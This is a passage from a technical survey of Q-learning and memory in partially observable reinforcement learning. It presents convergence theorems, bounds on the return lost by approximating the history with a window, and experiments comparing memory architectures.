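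The theorem sets the step size to $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the pair so far. Each estimate is then essentially the plain average of all its past targets, which simplifies the proof. If the targets used the limit $Q^*$ for the value of the next agent state, their average would converge to $Q^*(z,a)$ by ergodicity. The real targets use the current estimates, which changes each target by at most $\gamma$ times the largest current error. In the long run, the largest error therefore cannot exceed $\gamma$ times itself, so it goes to zero.

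The agent state and the actions must take finitely many values, but the hidden state may be continuous, and the reward may depend on variables the agent never sees. The process need not start in a steady pattern. A machine that wears out permanently violates positivity, since the agent never sees it new again. Demand that alternates between high and low periods, each twice as long as the last, violates ergodicity, because the averages never converge.

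Kara and Yüksel illustrate the theorem with a machine that a hidden disturbance can break. If the disturbance is absent, it stays absent at the next step with probability 0.9, and if it is present, it disappears with probability 0.4. While it is present, the machine will be broken at the next step whatever the agent does. When it is absent, a working machine keeps working and a repair succeeds. A broken machine costs 1.5 per step, a repair costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.7. The agent sees only whether the machine works, and explores by repairing half the time.

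Q-learning converges to the policy of repairing whenever the machine is broken, which has a discounted cost of about 1.66. When the agent state also includes the previous reading, the learned policy waits one step before repairing, and the cost falls to about 1.59.

Waiting helps because a repair is less likely to succeed when the machine has just broken. In the exploration data, repairs of a broken machine succeed 53% of the time overall. If the machine was working one step ago, the disturbance must have just been present, and the chance of success is only 40%. If it was already broken, the chance is 58%. In the artificial MDP with two readings, a repair is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 45%.

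A state made up of two readings is still not Markov. After two broken readings, a repair has a 40% chance of success if the agent has just tried one and failed, and a 67% chance if it has not. The agent would have to include its last action in the state to tell these cases apart.

### Windows, beliefs and several agents

Kara and Yüksel apply the theorem to several kinds of agent state. It holds for a continuous state that the agent rounds to cells if the underlying process is ergodic and exploration tries every action in every cell. For a window of recent observations and actions, they require that the hidden process be ergodic and that every observation have positive probability in every hidden state, so that every window is possible.

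An agent that knows the model can instead compute the belief and round it to one of finitely many cells. According to Kara and Yüksel's review, good performance then requires a weaker form of filter stability than a window does. But the starting belief needs more care, because exploration may never reach some cells. The learned policy must not lead the agent into those cells, since their estimates would be meaningless.

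When several agents learn at once, their changing policies may keep the averages from settling. Kara and Yüksel describe an algorithm that avoids this by dividing learning into long phases:

1. During a phase, every agent keeps its policy fixed, apart from some random experimentation, and runs Q-learning on its own agent state. The theorem then applies to each agent separately.
2. At the end of the phase, each agent compares the estimated cost of its policy with the lowest cost that its Q-values suggest.
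3. If the two are close in every agent state, the agent keeps its policy. Otherwise it sometimes switches to a randomly chosen one.

With long enough phases, the agents reach a subjective equilibrium with high probability, provided one exists and some sequence of such switches leads to it. Outside special cases such as symmetric games, it is not known when a subjective equilibrium exists.

The theorem guarantees convergence, but the quality of the resulting policy depends on how much the agent state leaves out. Chandak and colleagues measure this by the largest prediction error over all possible histories. Kara and Yüksel object that this is too strict for POMDPs, where filter stability usually limits the error only on average.

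For example, suppose a sensor shows the hidden state exactly but returns a blank with probability 0.1, independently at each step. A window of ten readings contains everything useful unless all ten are blank, which happens with probability $10^{-10}$. The average error is therefore tiny and shrinks tenfold with each further reading, but the worst-case error does not shrink, because an all-blank window is always possible. A bound based on the worst case would show no benefit from longer windows.

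### When the limit is correct

On some non-Markov states, Q-learning finds the true optimal values. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, presents a condition from earlier work with Marcus Hutter: all histories that share an agent state must have the same optimal action values,

$$Q^*(h,a) = Q^*(h',a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The histories may still differ in their rewards and in the agent states that follow, provided these differences cancel. Every information state meets this condition, but so do some agent states that fail both tests for an information state.

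Majeed proves convergence for bounded rewards, the usual step sizes and an agent state that keeps returning to all its values. For each history, the expected target is a function of the current estimates. This function shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its size and leaves the true optimal values unchanged. Every update therefore moves the estimates towards the same point on average, whatever history it came from. In terms of Chandak and colleagues' split, the offset is zero after every history once the estimates are correct, so the limit no longer depends on the exploring policy.

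One of Majeed's examples has four locations, a, b, c and d, and one action. The agent cannot distinguish a from b, or c from d. From a it moves to b or c with equal probability, and from b it always moves to c, so the agent state is not Markov. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of c and d is 5.26 and the value of a and b is 4.74. The expected discounted value of the next location is therefore lower from a than from b, by $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.526$. The agent receives a reward of 0.237 at a and none at b, which exactly makes up the difference. In simulations, Q-learning converged to these values.

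In a second example, an agent enters keys, and the probability that the environment accepts a key depends on the share of keys accepted so far. This probability depends on the whole history, but Majeed sets the rewards so that the optimal values do not, and Q-learning again finds them.

In both examples, a small change to one reward would break the condition. A designer normally cannot check it in advance, because that would require knowing the optimal values. Majeed calls the condition necessary for Q-learning to converge, but it is necessary only for convergence to the correct values. In the switching problem, choosing A is worth 10 after B and 8 after A, which violates the condition, yet Q-learning still converges to wrong values.

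### When exploration follows the estimates

In practice, agents rarely explore with a fixed policy. A common method, $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one otherwise. The policy that generates the data then changes with the estimates, so the theorems above no longer apply.

Suppose the agent in the switching problem takes the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. If A's estimate stayed higher forever, the exploring policy would be fixed, and the estimates would converge to $Q(A) = 6.4$ and $Q(B) = 8$, which would make B's higher. If B's estimate stayed higher forever, A's would likewise end up higher. The greedy policy therefore keeps changing for as long as the agent learns.

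*Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) shows that in some POMDPs no policy is greedy for the values learned while following it. Q-learning cannot converge to any policy in such a problem, and neither can Sarsa, a related algorithm whose target uses the agent's actual next action instead of the best one.

In other problems, Q-learning can settle on any of several policies, because the values learned while following each one favour that same policy. Suppose that repeating B earns 1, repeating A earns 0.2, and changing the action earns −1. When the agent favours A, its average reward is $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.08$ for A and $-0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$ for B, so it continues to favour A. When it favours B, it continues to favour B. Always playing B earns five times as much per step as always playing A, but an agent that starts by favouring A may never switch to B. Learning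 from a fixed policy that chose both actions equally often would have led it to B.

Part of the difficulty is that $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration is discontinuous: a tiny change in the estimates can raise an action's probability from 10% to 90%. Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, prove that if the action probabilities change continuously with the estimates, some set of estimates reproduces itself. The softmax rule is one such method. It picks A with probability

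$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(A)-Q(B))/\tau}},$$

where $\tau > 0$ controls how random the choice is. In the switching problem, the only such fixed point has both estimates at zero. The agent then flips a fair coin, which earns 0 on average. This is far better than $-8$ or $-10$, but the theorem does not say that learning will reach the fixed point.

An agent could also keep its exploring policy fixed for long phases, as in the algorithm for several agents. The estimates would then converge within each phase. But if the agent adopted its new preference after every phase, it would alternate forever between favouring A and favouring B.

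### Periodic Q-learning

In the switching problem, a policy that varies over time can do much better than a fixed one, as the earlier comparison of policies with and without a clock showed. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, therefore learn policies that repeat in a cycle of $L$ steps. The agent keeps $L$ tables of estimates, one for each position in the cycle. At position $\ell$ it updates table $\ell$, using the next table for the value of the next agent state:

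$$Q^{\ell}(Z_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q^{\ell}(Z_t,A_t) + \alpha_t\left(R_t + \gamma\max_a Q^{\ell+1}(Z_{t+1},a) - Q^{\ell}(Z_t,A_t)\right).$$

After the last table comes the first again. The exploring policy may also vary over the cycle.

The tables converge to the solution of an artificial MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities vary over the same cycle. At each position, these rewards and probabilities are averages over the hidden states that the exploring policy produces there. The theorem requires that the frequencies of these hidden states settle and that the agent tries every action in every agent state at every position. The algorithm amounts to ordinary Q-learning with the position added to the agent state, so convergence also follows from Kara and Yüksel's theorem if the step sizes depend on visit counts as that theorem requires.

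In the switching problem, let $L = 2$, and let the exploring policy pick A with probability 0.6 at odd steps and 0.4 at even steps. At an odd step, the previous action was B with probability 0.6, so A earns 0.2 on average and B earns $-0.2$. At an even step, these averages are swapped. As before, the better action has a value of 2 at each step and the worse one 1.6. But the greedy policy now plays A at odd steps and B at even steps, which earns 10 instead of $-10$.

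This works only if the exploring policy varies. If it picks A with probability 0.6 at every step, B has the higher value in both tables and the return is $-10$ again.

Sinha and colleagues found the same sensitivity in an experiment with six hidden states, two observations and two actions. The agent state was the latest observation, and the discount factor was 0.9. They ran Q-learning 25 times with each of six exploring policies, three for a two-step cycle and three for ordinary Q-learning. The estimates came close to the theorem's limits. The table gives the returns of the resulting greedy policies. The first and third exploring policies favour opposite actions after each observation, and the periodic versions also reverse these preferences at every step.

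| | First exploring policy | Uniform | Third exploring policy | Best deterministic policy of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.0 | 1.064 | 2.633 | 2.633 |
| Periodic Q-learning, $L = 2$ | 6.793 | 1.064 | 0.532 | 6.793 |

With a good exploring policy, periodic Q-learning earned 2.6 times as much as ordinary Q-learning at its best, but with a poor one it earned less than ordinary Q-learning with uniform exploration. Under uniform exploration, the two tables converged to the same values, so the cycle made no difference. The experiment covers only one small problem, and Sinha and colleagues give no method for choosing a good exploring policy.

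The length of the cycle matters too, and longer is not always better. For the row of numbered cells in which the agent sees only one of two colours, Sinha and colleagues searched all deterministic periodic policies:

| Cycle length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best return | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

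A cycle of four steps does worse than a cycle of three because it cannot reproduce a three-step pattern, while a cycle of six can reproduce it and so does at least as well as a cycle of three. But longer cycles slow learning, because with a cycle of length $L$ each table gets only one update every $L$ steps. Sinha and colleagues also expect good exploring policies to be harder to find for longer cycles.

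A periodic policy can even substitute for memory. In a T-maze whose corridor has $2n$ identical cells, a window must cover more than $2n$ steps to include the signal at the start. Sinha and colleagues construct a policy that repeats every three steps, uses only the latest observation and works for every $n$. The agent leaves the start at once after one signal and waits one step after the other. It then moves two cells in every three steps, so the signal determines its position in the cycle when it reaches the junction, and that position determines whether it goes up or down.

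The convergence theorem does not imply that periodic Q-learning would find this policy. If the exploring policy behaves the same way after both signals, the arrival time at the junction contains no information about the goal, so going up and going down look equally good. The proof also requires an exploring policy that does not change with the estimates, so it does not cover $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration or Sarsa.

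## How much a Markov approximation loses

Q-learning, bootstrapping critics and methods that fit an MDP to the agent state and solve it all treat the agent state as if it were Markov. The agent state is adequate for control if the resulting policy has nearly as high a return as the best policy that uses the full history. The difference between the two returns is the *loss*.

A small loss does not require accurate prediction. Take the drifting quantity from the Kalman filter example, and let a controller push it by $u_t$:

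$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t.$$

Both noises have variance 1, and the goal is to keep the average of $x^2$ small. The best controller cancels its estimate of $x$ at every step. Only the estimation error, with variance 0.618, and the new drift remain, so the average of $x^2$ is 1.618. After this cancellation, the predicted next value is zero, so the next estimate is 0.618 times the next reading. The memoryless policy $u_t = -0.618\,y_t$ therefore has no loss in the long run. Yet the latest reading is not an information state, because under most other policies older readings help to predict the next one.

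The loss also depends on how the agent finds its policy. In Gözel's linear system, the best memoryless controller had a cost only 10.4% higher than that of the best controller with memory, but bootstrapping favoured a gain with a cost 35% higher than that of the best memoryless controller. The bounds in this section mostly concern policies that are optimal in some approximate model.

### From prediction errors to lost return

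An information state predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. Subramanian and colleagues ask what happens if both predictions are slightly wrong. Suppose a designer has a model of the agent state with rewards $\hat r(z,a)$ and transition probabilities $\hat P(z' \mid z,a)$. The agent state is an *approximate information state* with errors $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every history $h$ that leads to $z$ and every action $a$,

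$$\left|\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h,a] - \hat r(z,a)\right| \le \varepsilon, \qquad d\left(P(Z_{t+1} \mid h,a),\ \hat P(\,\cdot \mid z,a)\right) \le \delta.$$

Here $d$ is a distance between probability distributions. One choice is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most $\delta$ and the values of a function $f$ lie in an interval of width $\text{span}(f)$, the averages of $f$ under the two distributions differ by at most $\delta\,\text{span}(f)$.

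Solving the model gives values $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the true optimal value $Q^*(h,a)$ and the model's value $\hat Q(z,a)$. It has three sources:

- The model's reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$.
- The model gives the next agent state the wrong probabilities, which changes the expected future value by at most $\gamma\delta\,\text{span}(\hat V)$.
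- The values at the next step are themselves wrong by at most $\Delta$, which counts for $\gamma\Delta$ after discounting.

So $\Delta \le \varepsilon + \gamma\delta\,\text{span}(\hat V) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\delta\,\text{span}(\hat V)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same argument bounds the error in the model's predicted return for its own best policy. That policy may earn up to $\Delta$ less than predicted, while the best policy with full history may earn up to $\Delta$ more than that prediction, so the loss from using the model's policy is at most $2\Delta$.

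The switching problem shows that this bound cannot be improved in general. The agent always sees a blank observation, so its agent state never changes and $\delta = 0$. If the model gives both actions a reward of 0 and the true rewards are $\pm1$, then $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 20. Always choosing B is optimal in this model but earns $-10$ under the true rewards, while an agent with full history earns 10, so the loss equals the bound.

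Sinha and Mahajan point out that the bound also covers the limit of Q-learning, because that limit solves a model of this kind. When the exploring policy picked A with probability 0.6, the model's rewards were 0.2 for B and $-0.2$ for A. The largest reward error is 1.2, which gives a bound of 24. The actual loss is again 20.

Total variation is a harsh measure for continuous states. Suppose a model always predicts a cart's next position one centimetre too far to the right. The true and predicted positions never coincide, so $\delta = 1$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound can be as high as 180, although no policy can lose more than 10. Subramanian and colleagues' theorem also allows the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The steepest slope of $\hat V$ then replaces its span. If $\hat V$ changes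 by at most 5 per metre, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{0.1} \times 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 5 = 0.9.$$

The theorem also covers agents that know the POMDP but round their beliefs. In a problem with two hidden states, rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, rounding probabilities to the nearest 0.01 lowers the expected discounted return by at most 5.6, where the largest possible loss is 20. An earlier bound, with $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator, gives 20. Rounding to the nearest 0.0001 reduces the newer bound to 0.056.

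Designers can estimate both prediction errors from data, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest learning the agent state by minimizing a weighted sum of $\varepsilon^2$ and $\delta^2$. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, object that this training reduces the average error on recorded histories, whereas the theorem's bound depends on the largest error over all possible histories.

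### Why small errors matter more over long horizons

Chandak and colleagues give a simpler bound with a single error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the agent state, the action and the next observation. For every history, let the agent state's probabilities for the next observation be within a total variation distance $e$ of the history's. Then the reward error and the error in predicting the next agent state are both at most $e$. Since values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$,

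$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(e + \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}\right) = \frac{e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are wrong by at most 1 out of a possible 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 100 out of a possible 100, so it doesn't rule out any error. The bound on the loss is twice as large in both cases.

This growth is partly real. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, and the model leaves out a 1% chance at each step that it breaks down for good. The controller can choose this machine or a safe one that earns 0.99 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the model gives values of 100 and 99, so the controller picks the risky machine. Its true value is

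$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} = 50.3,$$

and the loss is 48.7. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the same mistake costs only 0.73.

The breakdown causes such a large loss because the controller can never recover from it. In many control problems a good controller can recover from any setback within a few steps, so the values of different agent states are close together. If they differ by at most 5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound with $\text{span}(\hat V)$ limits the loss to 11.9 instead of 200. The same bound on the loss therefore requires a much smaller one-step error when mistakes are irreversible than when the controller can correct them.

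### Filter stability and the superstate MDP

In a POMDP, the error from dropping old observations depends on how quickly those observations stop affecting the belief. One can make this dependence precise with the *superstate MDP*, whose states are windows of the last $L$ actions and observations. Each window gets the belief that Bayes' rule would produce if the POMDP's initial state distribution applied just before the window began. Averaging over this belief gives the rewards and transition probabilities.

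The agent interacts with the POMDP, not the superstate MDP. In the POMDP, the next observation depends on the belief given the full history. The two processes are close under filter stability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, assume that for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1, any two histories with the same last $L$ steps lead to beliefs within a total variation distance of $(1-\rho)^L$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $L = 3$, the distance is at most 1/8.

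A filter can forget its old belief either because the hidden state changes randomly enough that its past stops mattering, or because the observations are informative enough to override that belief. If the sensor measures the state exactly, a single reading overrides it.

Anjarlekar and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every update multiplies the distance between any two beliefs by at most $1-\rho$. In *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) derive this one-step property from two conditions. Every hidden state must follow every other with probability at least $\alpha$, and every observation must have probability at least $\beta$ in every hidden state. With $S$ hidden states, they obtain $\rho = S\alpha\beta$.

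Their own test environment, Probe, is a counterexample to the one-step property. It has two hidden states that swap with probability 0.05 per step, and a probing action that shows the correct state with probability 0.975. Suppose the first state has probability 0.002 after one history and 0.057 after another. If a probe then points to the first state, these probabilities rise to 0.68 and 0.81, and this surprising observation widens the gap between them from 0.055 to 0.13.

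Huang and colleagues' weaker condition does hold in Probe. From either state, the probabilities of staying and of switching are both at least 0.05, so two beliefs updated on the same $L$ steps differ by at most $0.95^L$, whatever the observations. This is enough to bound the error from truncating history.

Some problems have no filter stability at all. Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm in CheeseMaze, which has a row of five cells and three identical-looking corridors leading down from it, with the goal at the end of the middle one. An agent that moves back and forth in the lower cells of the left corridor gets the same observations as it would in the right one. An agent with full history knows which side it is on, but no fixed window is always long enough to show this. Even so, short windows worked well in the experiment. A window of one step did poorly, but two steps did much better,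 and four did only slightly better than two. A good policy does not linger in the side corridors, so the histories that violate filter stability hardly matter.

### How long the window must be

Under their assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that the optimal values of the POMDP and the superstate MDP differ after every history by at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,(1-\rho)^L}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. This compares values in two models, which is not the same as the loss of a policy that the agent actually uses. When rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, however, the argument for approximate information states gives the same expression for the loss. The reward error is at most $r_{\max}(1-\rho)^L$ and the error in the next window's probabilities is at most $(1-\rho)^L$, so $\Delta$ is at most half of the expression above.

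With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the bound is $200 \times 0.5^L$. It first falls below 0.1 at $L = 11$, where it is 0.098. The table gives the required length for other values, and the number of possible windows of that length when there are four possible actions and four possible observations.

| $\rho$ | $\gamma$ | Steps needed for a bound below 0.1 | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|---|
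| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | $16^{11} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 18 | $16^{18} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 73 | $16^{73} \approx 8 \times 10^{87}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 116 | $16^{116} \approx 5 \times 10^{139}$ |

At $\rho = 0.5$, lengthening the window by one step halves the error but multiplies the number of windows by 16. Even the easiest case in the table has far too many windows for an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each one.

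Anjarlekar and colleagues have a tighter bound under their stronger assumption. With $q = (1-\rho)^L$, it is

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,q}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma\,r_{\max}\,q}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma q)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this gives 5.0 instead of 6.25 at $L = 5$, but 0.0973 instead of 0.0977 at $L = 11$. Getting the guaranteed error below 0.1 still takes eleven steps. The improvement is substantial only when $q$ is not small compared with $1-\gamma$, and the guaranteed error is then large anyway.

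### Learning in the superstate MDP

An agent that does not know the POMDP has to learn the window's values or transition probabilities from data that the superstate MDP did not generate. Several recent results show that the additional error from this mismatch also shrinks as $(1-\rho)^L$.

Anjarlekar and colleagues use ordinary one-step bootstrapping with a linear critic, a weighted sum of features of the window and action. After each round of critic training, the policy shifts probability towards actions with high estimated values. They measure *regret*, which adds up the gap between the best policy's value and the current policy's value over all $N$ steps of learning. Their bound has the form

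$$N\left(\xi_{\text{features}} + \xi_{\text{window}}\right) + O\left(N^{3/4}\log N\right).$$

The last term divided by $N$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, but more data does not reduce the errors due to the features and the window. $\xi_{\text{window}}$ shrinks geometrically with the length of the window, and better features reduce $\xi_{\text{features}}$.

Huang and colleagues replace the linear critic with a neural network, which can fit the values more closely as it gets wider. They improve the policy by *policy mirror descent*, which multiplies the probability of each action $a$ after window $B$ by $e^{\kappa \hat Q(B,a)}$, where $\kappa$ is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Over $N$ steps of experience, their algorithm makes $N^{1/3}$ updates and trains the critic for $N^{2/3}$ steps before each one. The regret then grows as $N^{5/6}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is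 sublinear, so the average gap goes to zero, but halving it takes 64 times as much data.

This result requires the window and the network to grow with the amount of data. The window length must be at least $\log N / (3\,|\log(1-\rho)|)$, and each layer must have at least $N^2$ units. For a million steps at $\rho = 0.5$, the window needs only seven steps, but each layer needs $10^{12}$ units, which is impractical. With a fixed window and network, the bound again has terms proportional to $N$. The theorem also assumes that the training data cover the situations that the best superstate policy visits.

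Both regret bounds use the value of the learner's policy in the superstate MDP instead of its actual return in the POMDP. Using actual returns would not change the rate in Huang and colleagues' result, because with the required window length the two values differ by an amount of order $N^{-1/3}$, which adds only about $N^{2/3}$ to the regret.

Jordan and Kamgarpour bound the actual loss directly, with a simpler algorithm:

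1. Choose actions uniformly at random and record one long run.
2. Count how often each action in each window leads to each next window, and use these frequencies as transition probabilities.
3. Solve the estimated MDP and use its best policy.

If the window contains $m$ observations, rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 and the estimated probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the superstate MDP's, the loss is at most

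$$\frac{3\varepsilon + 4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For a fixed window, the required data grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as in an ordinary MDP. Earlier analyses of bootstrapping implied $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ would take 16 times as much data rather than four times. But with $A$ actions, each extra step in the window multiplies the required data by about $(A/\beta)^2$. In Probe, which has three actions and $\beta = 0.025$, this factor is 14,400.

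The theorem also applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at least $2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$. Probe has $\rho = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.025 = 0.0025$, so even a window of five observations requires $\varepsilon \ge 1.98$, although no estimated probability can be wrong by more than 1. Even so, the policies learned in the experiment approached the best value in the superstate MDP for each window length from one to five, and that value rose with window length.

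### Linear systems

Short windows often do well in linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the Kalman filter's estimate takes the place of the belief. Once the filter's gain $K$ becomes constant, each update multiplies the error in the old estimate by $(I-KC)F$, where $F$ describes the dynamics and $C$ the sensors. If the sensors detect every part of the motion that does not die out on its own, and noise keeps disturbing those parts, repeated updates shrink this error geometrically, even when the system itself is unstable.

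For the drifting quantity, let the cost now be the average of $x^2 + u^2$, which also penalizes control. The best controller applies $u = -0.618\,\hat x$ and has a cost of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.236$. The table shows how much the cost rises when the controller keeps this gain but estimates $x$ from only the last few readings and the actions between them.

| Readings in the window | Excess cost |
|---|---|
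| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.31% |
| 4 | 0.045% |

Each extra reading reduces the excess about sevenfold. Each step multiplies the weight on old readings by 0.382, and because the cost is quadratic, each extra reading multiplies the excess by the square of that, about 0.146.

Memory is worth even less than these figures suggest, because a controller that sees only the latest reading can lower its gain to 0.41, which reduces its excess cost from 17% to 1.1%. If the sensor's noise variance is 100 instead of 1, the window needs about 26 readings to come within 1% of the best cost, but the memoryless policy $u = -0.083\,y$ comes within 2.2%. Memoryless policies can do this well because $x$ itself retains each small correction, so the corrections for many noisy readings add up and their errors partly cancel.

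Control based only on the current observation does not work for every linear system. For example, a cart on a frictionless track may have only a position sensor. A force proportional to the measured position acts like a spring, so the cart never comes to rest. The controller also needs the velocity, which it can estimate from two successive readings.

### Memory that fades as a power law

Under geometric forgetting, the required window stays short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. In some processes, the influence of the past fades much more slowly. For example, correlations in river flows and internet traffic can fall roughly as a power of the time between readings.

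Suppose a controller measures $x$ exactly and wants to keep it near zero, and

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + n_t.$$

The controller can work out past disturbances $n_t$ from the readings and its own actions. Its best action cancels $x_t$ and its prediction of $n_t$, so the average of $x^2$ equals the variance of the prediction error. Fractional noise, a standard model of long memory, has a parameter $d$ between 0 and 0.5, and the correlation between disturbances $k$ steps apart falls as $k^{2d-1}$. At $d = 0.4$, disturbances 1,000 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.17.

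Predicting from the last $L$ disturbances instead of all of them raises the variance by a fraction of about $d^2/L$. At $d = 0.4$, limiting the increase to 1% takes 16 past disturbances, 0.1% takes 160 and 0.01% takes 1,600. In the linear system with the very noisy sensor, each tenfold reduction in the increase takes only 11 or 12 more readings.

The window for a 1% excess is still short, even though the correlations last for thousands of steps. Long memory requires a long window when the approximation must be very accurate, as it must be under the general bounds when $\gamma$ is close to 1. If beliefs with the same last $L$ steps differed by $1/L$ instead of $0.5^L$, the bound of 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ would require a window of more than 2,000 steps instead of 11.

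Chandak and colleagues prove that if the influence of the distant past fades, a long enough finite window brings the prediction error below any target, but their proof does not give the required length. If the influence fades as a power law, a window may also be the wrong kind of memory. Several running averages that decay at different rates can track a power law over a wide range of times while storing far fewer numbers than a window would.

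### When no short memory is enough

Without filter stability, a crucial observation may lie arbitrarily far in the past, and even an agent that knows the POMDP may be unable to compute a good policy. Planning over a limited number of steps in a POMDP is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, including every problem in NP.

The difficulty comes from having to act well without knowing the hidden state. Suppose a condition is drawn at random from a long list and hidden from the agent. A row of switches is then set one by one, alternately by the agent and at random, and the agent earns a reward if the final settings satisfy the hidden condition. To guarantee the reward, the agent needs a plan that satisfies every condition on the list, however the random switches are set. Deciding whether such a plan exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

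Learning can be hard even with unlimited computing power because, as Jordan and Kamgarpour note, finding a near-optimal policy may take exponentially many samples. For example, a combination lock with 20 binary choices and no feedback until the end has about a million combinations. Its observations carry no information, so neither memory nor a better model of them would shorten the search.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) identifies a broad class of easier problems, called *observable* POMDPs, in which different beliefs about the hidden state always lead to noticeably different probabilities for the next observation. With two hidden states and a sensor that is right 70% of the time, if two beliefs differ by 0.1, the probability of each observation differs by 0.04. The T-maze is not observable, because its corridor looks the same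 whatever the starting signal was.

Observability implies a form of filter stability however the hidden state moves. This stability limits the difference between beliefs on average rather than after every history, which is enough for planning. The required window grows logarithmically with the size of the problem and the accuracy, so an algorithm can plan over all windows in *quasipolynomial* time, roughly $n^{\log n}$ for a problem of size $n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is about $10^{30}$ with a base-2 logarithm, compared with $10^9$ for $n^3$ and $10^{301}$ for $2^n$.

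Golowich and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which ruled out substantially faster algorithms for observable POMDPs, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis states that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The lower bound therefore no longer rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for observable POMDPs, although neither refutation provides one. General POMDP planning is still PSPACE-complete, since that result never depended on the hypothesis.

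## Experiments with memory in trained agents

Experiments like the one in CheeseMaze show how much memory an agent needs in a particular task, which worst-case bounds cannot do. They also show whether the agent learns to use that memory well. The table lists the usual kinds of experiment.

| Memory | What it stores | How the agent gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked observations | The last few observations, unchanged | The designer sets the length of the window |
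| Recurrent network | A fixed number of activations, updated at every step | Training for reward, usually together with the policy |
| Transformer | Every observation in its context | Training for reward or on recorded data |
| Learned discrete state | One label out of a small set | Training for reward |
| Predictive representation | Activations that predict the next reward and observation | Training on prediction errors |

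A window of recent observations drops old signals, and a recurrent network may never learn to keep them. A transformer still has the original observations in its context, but each step takes more computation as the context grows.

### Training memory for reward or for prediction

ASMPG, the algorithm of Kar and colleagues, trains a discrete memory for reward. They compared it with two versions of Subramanian and colleagues' method, AIS-KL and AIS-MMD, which train the memory to predict. The two versions use different measures of the distance between predicted and actual distributions. The test covered five small simulated problems:

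| Environment | What the agent sees | What it has to infer | Memory labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheeseMaze | One of 7 observations for 11 locations | Its location | 8 |
| HallwayNavigation | Walls next to its cell | Its location in a 7-by-4 grid | 8 |
| HealthcareTreatment | The patient's health | Toxicity and resistance from past treatment | 3 |
| MachineRepair | Whether the machine is healthy or degraded | Accumulated wear | 8 |
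| VelocityOnlyCartPole | Two velocities | The cart's position and the pole's angle | 4 |

In HealthcareTreatment, for example, aggressive treatment has the largest immediate benefit, but it is toxic and makes later treatment less effective. The agent receives a reward of 50 for recovery and −50 for failure.

Kar and colleagues ran each method ten times in each environment, for a million steps per run, and evaluated it every 10,000 steps. ASMPG's average learning curve was better than both baselines' in all five environments. ASMPG also had the highest median in all five when they compared the best of the 100 evaluations from each run.

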